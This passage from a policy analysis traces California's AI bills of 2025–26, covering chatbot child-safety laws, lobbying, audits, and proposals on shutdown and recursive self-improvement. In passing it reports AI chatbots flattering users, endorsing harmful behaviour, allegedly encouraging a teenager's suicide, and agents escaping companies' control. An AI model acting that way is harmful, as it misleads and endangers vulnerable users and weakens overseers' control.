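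As introduced, AB 1064 would have created a state board to set standards for AI products used by children and to classify those products by risk. The Senate removed the board and narrowed the bill to companion chatbots. McGuire led the Senate at the time, but that alone doesn't show that he asked for the change. Both chambers passed the narrower bill.

TechNet and other technology associations still opposed AB 1064, arguing that its standard was vague and would cut students off from useful tools. Newsom made a similar argument when he vetoed the bill on the same day he signed SB 243. In his veto message, he supported the goal of protecting minors but warned that such broad restrictions could unintentionally ban them from using chatbots. He added that young people needed to learn how to use AI safely.

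The dispute centered on the word "foreseeably". A chatbot that can discuss almost anything can sometimes produce harmful replies despite its safeguards, so a cautious company might have blocked all minors. Supporters could answer that the bill was meant to have this effect, because a company that can't make a companion chatbot safe for children shouldn't offer them one. The veto doesn't show that lobbying changed Newsom's mind, since he could have reached the same conclusion on his own.

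### Campaign money and lobbying

AI and cryptocurrency companies spent $39 million on California politics in 2025. The two industries have different goals, and the amount spent on AI policy alone was smaller. Meta spent $4.6 million lobbying the state that year.

In August 2025, a few weeks before the final votes on SB 53 and AB 1064, Meta announced a California super PAC called Mobilizing Economic Transformation Across California. Meta also created committees for elections in other states. By early 2026, it had put $65 million into its committees, including about $20 million for the California one. Another committee, California Leads, gets most of its money from Meta and Google.

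Super PACs matter because California limits direct contributions. In the 2025–26 election cycle, a company could give a legislative candidate no more than $5,900 per election, but an independent expenditure committee could spend any amount on the same race. Payments that a company makes to a charity or public body at an official's request, known as behested payments, also have no limit. The official must disclose the company, the recipient and the amount for any such payment of $5,000 or more.

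The industry totals don't show how much, if anything, companies gave to Rivas, McGuire or Limón, or to charities at their request. Even a payment linked to one of them would show only that the company had a reason to want that leader's goodwill.

Critics of the industry argue that this money buys access to legislators, and that a super PAC can influence them without spending anything, because they know it could fund attacks on them at the next election. Meta said it would support candidates of either party who favored innovation, and that state regulation threatened California's lead in technology.

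The votes of September 2025 give the critics' argument only limited support. Both SB 53 and AB 1064 passed after Meta announced its committee, and no Assembly Democrat voted against SB 53. If the threat had an effect, it more likely affected the amendments, which legislators and lobbyists negotiate in private. But Newsom's objections would also explain many of the changes to SB 53.

### Federal attempts to block state AI laws

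In the spring of 2025, the U.S. House of Representatives passed a large budget bill that included a ten-year ban on enforcing most state AI laws. The ban could have prevented California from enforcing these bills. The U.S. Senate removed the ban from the budget bill on July 1 by 99 votes to 1, about ten weeks before the California Assembly passed SB 53.

By voting for SB 53, Rivas chose not to wait for Congress, but that doesn't mean he opposed a national standard. Wiener himself told the Privacy Committee that a single federal law would be ideal, but he was "not holding [his] breath" because Congress had never passed even a basic data privacy law. SB 53 also allows the Office of Emergency Services to recognize federal rules that are at least as strict as the bill's.

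In December 2025, less than a month after Limón became pro Tem, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The order alone could not repeal SB 53 or SB 243. It also called for a federal law that would override state AI rules but leave state child safety protections in place. This exception gave California's legislators another reason to return to children's chatbots in 2026.

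## 2026: Limón's Senate, children's chatbots and outside testing of AI

In late 2025, in one of her first decisions as pro Tem, Limón changed where the Senate sends AI bills by creating a Committee on Privacy, Digital Technologies, and Consumer Protection. The committee's first year of work included SB 1119, a children's chatbot bill much stricter than SB 243, which Newsom had signed in October 2025. Newsom signed SB 1119 on September 10, 2026.

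### The new privacy committee

Until then, the Senate's guide to referral had no entry for AI. A resolution by Senator Angelique Ashby added the new committee to the guide from February 1, 2026 (BillTrack50, *SR 74*). The committee covers AI, data privacy, digital technology and the security of personal information, according to its web page, *Welcome to the Standing Committee on Privacy, Digital Technologies, and Consumer Protection*. It also handles bills about the state's Department of Technology and privacy agency.

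Limón explained the committee mainly in terms of privacy. She said it would work on privacy issues beyond technology, according to Bloomberg Government's *New California Senate Leader Limón Spotlights Data Protection* (2025), which gave insurance and health care as examples. Bloomberg Law's *New State Senate Leader Eyes Privacy Policy* (2025) reported that the Senate was following a model from the Assembly, where Bauer-Kahan's privacy committee had already handled SB 1047 and SB 53. The article also noted Limón's earlier work on consumer protection, including a state law on cryptocurrency kiosks. This is good evidence that she cared about personal data, but weaker evidence that she wanted stricter AI regulation.

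The committee's membership is stronger evidence of Limón's approach to AI. Christopher Cabaldon is the chair, and the committee's *Agenda* (2026) for April 13 lists Wiener, who wrote SB 53, Padilla, who wrote SB 243, and Jerry McNerney, who wrote SB 813, among the members. Limón probably wouldn't have given seats to all three if she wanted to slow down AI bills. But senators often ask for committees that handle their own subjects, so she may simply have granted their requests.

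The committee held seven bill hearings between April 6 and June 29. CalMatters' *Senate Standing Committee on Privacy, Digital Technologies, and Consumer Protection* shows that on April 20 alone it took up SB 1119 and five other bills on AI or automation:

- SB 903, on AI in mental health care
- SB 947, on employers' use of automated decisions
- SB 951, on notice to workers displaced by technology
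- SB 1011, on AI in utility infrastructure
- SB 1248, on automated decisions by state agencies

It later heard Assembly bills too, including AB 1979, on AI in patient care.

Several of these bills passed the Legislature, including SB 903, SB 947, SB 1119 and AB 1979 (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026, *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills*), so the leadership did not use the new committee to quietly block AI bills. SB 1119 went to two policy committees, the same number as SB 1047 and SB 53, because the new committee replaced Governmental Organization and Judiciary remained the other.

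The committee held a hearing specifically on frontier models only after the session ended. Its *Hearings* page lists papers for the October 21 meeting from the Secure AI Project, on frontier AI safety, and from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, on loss of control.

### Two bills with one text

When Newsom vetoed AB 1064 in 2025, he promised to work with the Legislature on another bill the next year. Padilla and Bauer-Kahan, who had written the two rival chatbot bills of 2025, then worked with Buffy Wicks to rewrite AB 2023 and SB 1119 as matching bills. They presented the bills in *Assemblymembers Bauer-Kahan and Wicks, and Senator Padilla, Introduce Legislation to Protect Children*, from Padilla's office.

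The authors gave no reason there for running two bills. The most likely reason is that both chambers could work on the text from the start, and if one bill stalled, the other could continue. Wicks also controlled the Assembly's suspense file as chair of its Appropriations Committee.

SB 1119's authors called it "Adam's Law" after Adam Raine, a California teenager who died by suicide in 2025. His family's lawsuit alleges that ChatGPT encouraged him over several months.

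The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119 (Padilla)* (2026), a staff analysis for a July 1 hearing, describes a bill that would require companion chatbot operators to assess the risks to children, take reasonable steps to reduce them, and undergo yearly outside audits. That summer's version of the bill kept SB 243's definition of a companion chatbot, which can include general-purpose systems such as ChatGPT and Gemini.

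The bill also set defaults that only a parent could change. A child could spend no more than an hour in one conversation and two hours a day in total. The chatbot would not remember earlier conversations, and it could not send notifications at night or during school hours.

Operators would need measures to stop a chatbot from encouraging self-harm, claiming to be human or discouraging a child from confiding in an adult. They would also have to prevent "excessively sycophantic" replies, which flatter users to keep them talking and are likely to impair their judgment. The staff cited a Stanford study in which AI answers endorsed deceptive, harmful or illegal behavior 49% more often than people did. Users also trusted the flattering systems more, which gives companies a commercial reason not to fix the problem.

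SB 1119 let companies keep offering chatbots to children but required them to take specific precautions. This avoided Newsom's main objection to AB 1064, that it might amount to a ban.

| Date in 2026 | Bill and stage | Vote |
|---|---|---|
| April | SB 1119, Senate privacy committee | 7–0 |
| April | SB 1119, Senate Judiciary | 13–0 |
| April | AB 2023, Assembly privacy committee | 13–2 |
| May 27 | AB 2023, Assembly floor | passed |
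| Before July 1 | SB 1119, Senate floor | 39–0 |
| August 31 | SB 1119, final passage | 64–4 in the Assembly |
| September 10 | SB 1119, signature | |

*Nation's Strongest Chatbot Protections for Children Advance in California Legislature*, another release from Padilla's office, reports the April votes. All but one senator voted for SB 1119, so Limón almost certainly did. Twelve Assembly members didn't vote, and the Assembly's total doesn't show whether or how Rivas voted.

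### Did a ballot measure force the Legislature to act?

California voters can pass laws directly, and the Legislature usually can't amend such a law without voter approval. A credible ballot measure therefore gives legislative leaders a reason to pass their own bill first.

After the veto of AB 1064, its sponsor, Common Sense Media, prepared a ballot measure called the California Kids AI Safety Act. The law firm Jenner & Block, in *California Continues to Lead on AI with New Legislation and Enforcement Steps*, expected it to qualify for the November 2026 ballot. Early in 2026, Common Sense Media joined with OpenAI on a new measure. Child safety advocates and other groups objected to the proposal and to a company helping to write its own rules. The advocacy group Children Now said the measure had "numerous loopholes". OpenAI and Common Sense Media then halted the effort.

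The ballot measure clearly influenced the text of the bills. The Assembly committee's staff wrote that both bills built on the measure's framework, which covered age checks, risk assessments, content, privacy, audits and enforcement. Its influence on Limón and Rivas is much less clear. Newsom had promised a bill before OpenAI and Common Sense Media began working together, and Padilla and Bauer-Kahan still had work to finish from 2025. The measure may have made the leaders more willing to act, but they would probably have faced a chatbot bill in 2026 without it.

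### What the industry sought and what changed

OpenAI backed the ballot measure, but the July analysis doesn't list it as a supporter or an opponent. Google and Meta aren't listed either. Trade associations made the industry's case instead.

A coalition led by the California Chamber of Commerce opposed SB 1119 unless it was amended. The coalition argued that companies could not predict what would count as severe emotional harm to a "reasonable child", since children differ so much in age and resilience. It called yearly risk assessments impractical and wanted the bill to ban specific conduct instead of sycophancy. It also objected that prosecutors could seek punitive damages without proving harm.

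TechNet pointed out that companies were still preparing to comply with SB 243. The new bill would give them a second, differently worded set of rules on break reminders and suicide prevention. Its strongest objection was to the two-hour limit. Because the bill's definition covers general-purpose systems, the limit would apply both to a lonely 13-year-old talking to an artificial friend and to a 17-year-old doing schoolwork. Parents could change it, but only if they knew about the setting and took the trouble.

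The American Innovators Network, which represents startups, warned that the rule on sycophancy might violate the First Amendment. The committee's staff disagreed, arguing that a chatbot generates its own text rather than passing on a message that a person composed. They also noted that a Florida judge had rejected a free speech defense by the chatbot company Character.AI in a wrongful death case. But no higher court had settled the question, so the law could still face a challenge.

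Some supporters wanted a stronger bill. A teachers' union and two children's groups asked for a ban on chatbots that simulate intimacy or friendship with children, and the staff suggested that Padilla consider the ban.

The authors' summary of the final bill, in *A Victory for Children*, from Padilla's office, shows movement in both directions.

| Subject | Bill in July | Final bill |
|---|---|---|
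| Risk assessment | Every year | Before release of a new or substantially modified chatbot |
| Notice to parents | Substantial risk of any harm the bill covers | Credible threat of imminent self-harm, or known self-harm |
| Flattery | Prevent "excessively sycophantic" replies | Take reasonable measures against excessive praise or flattery |
| Romantic roleplay | No specific rule | Take reasonable measures to prevent it |
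| Lawsuits by families | Any violation that causes actual harm | Violations of the rules on crisis referral, parental notice, default settings and harmful replies |
| Outside audits | Required | Required |

The industry won narrower provisions on risk assessment, parental notice and lawsuits. Children's advocates won the rule on romantic roleplay, but not a general ban on simulated friendship. Wicks said the authors had "negotiated for months with stakeholders", so the changes most likely came from them, though either leader's staff could have taken part.

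By the end of August, the three authors were promoting SB 1119 as their joint bill. AB 2023 had gone to the Senate in May (Common Sense Media, *Statement on California Assembly Passage of AB 2023 to Protect Children*, 2026), but they didn't mention it in their August 31 announcement, and SB 1119 had apparently replaced it.

The announcement gives the Senate vote as 39 to 0, the same as the vote before July. This may be that earlier total, or the Senate may have concurred in the Assembly's amendments by the same margin.

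Newsom signed the bill ten days later. It was part of a set of laws on children's internet use, according to LAist's *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* (2026). Tobey and colleagues describe SB 1119 as the only U.S. law that requires companion chatbot operators both to conduct comprehensive assessments of the risks to children and to undergo independent child safety audits.

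### SB 813 and the question of who checks the auditors

SB 813, by McNerney, dealt with the independent assessment of AI systems in general. The Assembly committee's staff suggested that Padilla align the audit rules in SB 1119 with those in SB 813 and Bauer-Kahan's AB 1405. Otherwise, companies might have faced several incompatible audit systems.

The California Society of Certified Public Accountants argued that its members were already qualified to do these audits under existing rules, and asked for an exemption from the Attorney General's audit regulations. It wanted all other auditors to be independent, to show that they were competent, and to answer to a body that could discipline them.

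Technology companies had a more basic objection to the audits in SB 1119. TechNet said that outside audits were expensive, exposed confidential information, and did not necessarily make products safer than a company's own testing would. But a company has an interest in passing its own tests. An auditor it pays can share that interest, and rules on auditors' independence are meant to address that problem.

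The Senate approved the final version of SB 813, the session's main bill on independent audits, 37 to 0. According to Tobey and colleagues, Newsom had signed legislation on such audits by September 15. This probably included SB 813.

### Limón and McGuire compared

Limón has a reputation for leading by consensus, and McGuire had one for keeping close control. This difference barely shows in the votes on AI bills. No senator voted against SB 53 when the Senate first passed it under McGuire, or against SB 1119 when it first passed under Limón.

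Outside audits are a better comparison. In 2025, legislators removed them from both SB 53 and SB 243. TechNet told the Assembly committee that the change to SB 243 had followed "industry engagement". In 2026, under Limón, legislators kept them in SB 1119 despite similar objections.

But the change of leader is only one possible explanation. After talks with Newsom's administration, SB 53 lost its audit requirement in the Assembly, which Rivas led in both years. By 2026 legislators had also seen more lawsuits over chatbots, and the governor had publicly promised to sign a bill.

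McNerney introduced SB 813 while McGuire led the Senate, and it passed under Limón. This may be another contrast between the two leaders, but many bills take two years, and an author may need the time to win over opponents. The new committee is also unclear evidence of Limón's leadership style. A leader who works by consensus might want to give a specialist chair more authority, but a leader who liked control could also have made the change within weeks of taking office, as Limón did.

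### What the leaders chose to talk about

Neither Limón nor Rivas made these bills a main focus. The announcement of SB 1119's final passage quotes its three authors and Adam Raine's parents, but not the two leaders.

Limón's summary of the year, *California Senate Finishes Legislative Year Moving Key Priorities Forward for All Californians* (2026), covers health care, housing, early and higher education, elections and natural resources. It does not mention AI, chatbots or the new privacy committee. SB 1119 was popular, had almost no opposition in the Senate and would have been easy to take credit for, so the omission suggests that AI was not among the subjects Limón most wanted the public to associate with the session. It doesn't show that she opposed or ignored the bills.

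Rivas's office said more about AI. In June it published *100 Ways Assembly Democrats are Improving Affordability and Everyday Quality of Life*, a list of bills the Assembly had just passed. The list includes AB 1988 under both child safety and AI. The bill would require chatbot operators to suspend the accounts of users who repeatedly threaten self-harm.

The other five AI bills on the list mostly concern work and health care. AB 1883 would limit AI surveillance of employees, AB 2656 would give public workers notice before their employers introduce generative AI, and AB 2545 would provide for a study of job losses. AB 1979 and AB 2575 would protect the judgment of health care professionals who use AI. The list also includes two bills on data centers' use of electricity and water. None of these bills regulates frontier models.

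AB 2023 is missing from the release, even though the Assembly had passed it shortly before and it went much further than AB 1988. Staff may have left it out because they expected SB 1119 to become the final bill. Rivas's own statement is about affordability, which he calls his "top priority", and he doesn't mention AI.

### After the November election

On October 27, after the session ended, Bauer-Kahan's committee questioned AI executives and experts about how SB 53 was working and about cases in which companies had lost control of AI agents. According to Leathley (2026), in *California lawmakers call for 'comprehensive' slate of AI safeguards and regulations*, Bauer-Kahan promised a "comprehensive" package of bills and said members would work on it "together as a caucus". Rivas leads that caucus.

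On November 18, Newsom released recommendations that went well beyond SB 53, the law he had signed a year earlier, which had lost its outside audits. According to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026), the recommendations call for independent testing of all AI developers at every stage of a model's development and use. They would also let the state order the shutdown of a dangerous model in an emergency and limit recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input.

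He will leave office before it is signed. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra takes office in January and has promised to move quickly on legislation.

Wiener is also leaving. He won Nancy Pelosi's seat in Congress in November, defeating Connie Chan, whom Pelosi had endorsed, according to CBS News' *San Francisco voters elect state Sen. Scott Wiener to succeed Nancy Pelosi* (2026). McGuire's final Senate term ended with the old session. Limón's seat was not on the ballot, and her term runs until 2028.

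Other politicians have taken up Wiener's subject. On December 4, Senator Josh Becker announced a bill to make AI safety keep pace with AI capabilities. Becker and Attorney General Rob Bonta call it the Keeping Human Control of AI Act, according to Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026). It would limit the share of computing power that the five fastest-moving AI companies could use for recursive self-improvement. The state's Office of Emergency Services would adjust the limits every three months, and independent experts would verify the companies' monthly safety reports.

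On December 7, KTVU's *California senator introduces 'landmark' AI bills* (2026) described a package of bills that includes emergency shutdown plans and a temporary moratorium on self-improving AI. Such proposals would restrict how companies develop AI, which SB 53 does not do. The Senate Rules Committee will decide whether the bills go only to the new privacy committee or to other committees as well.
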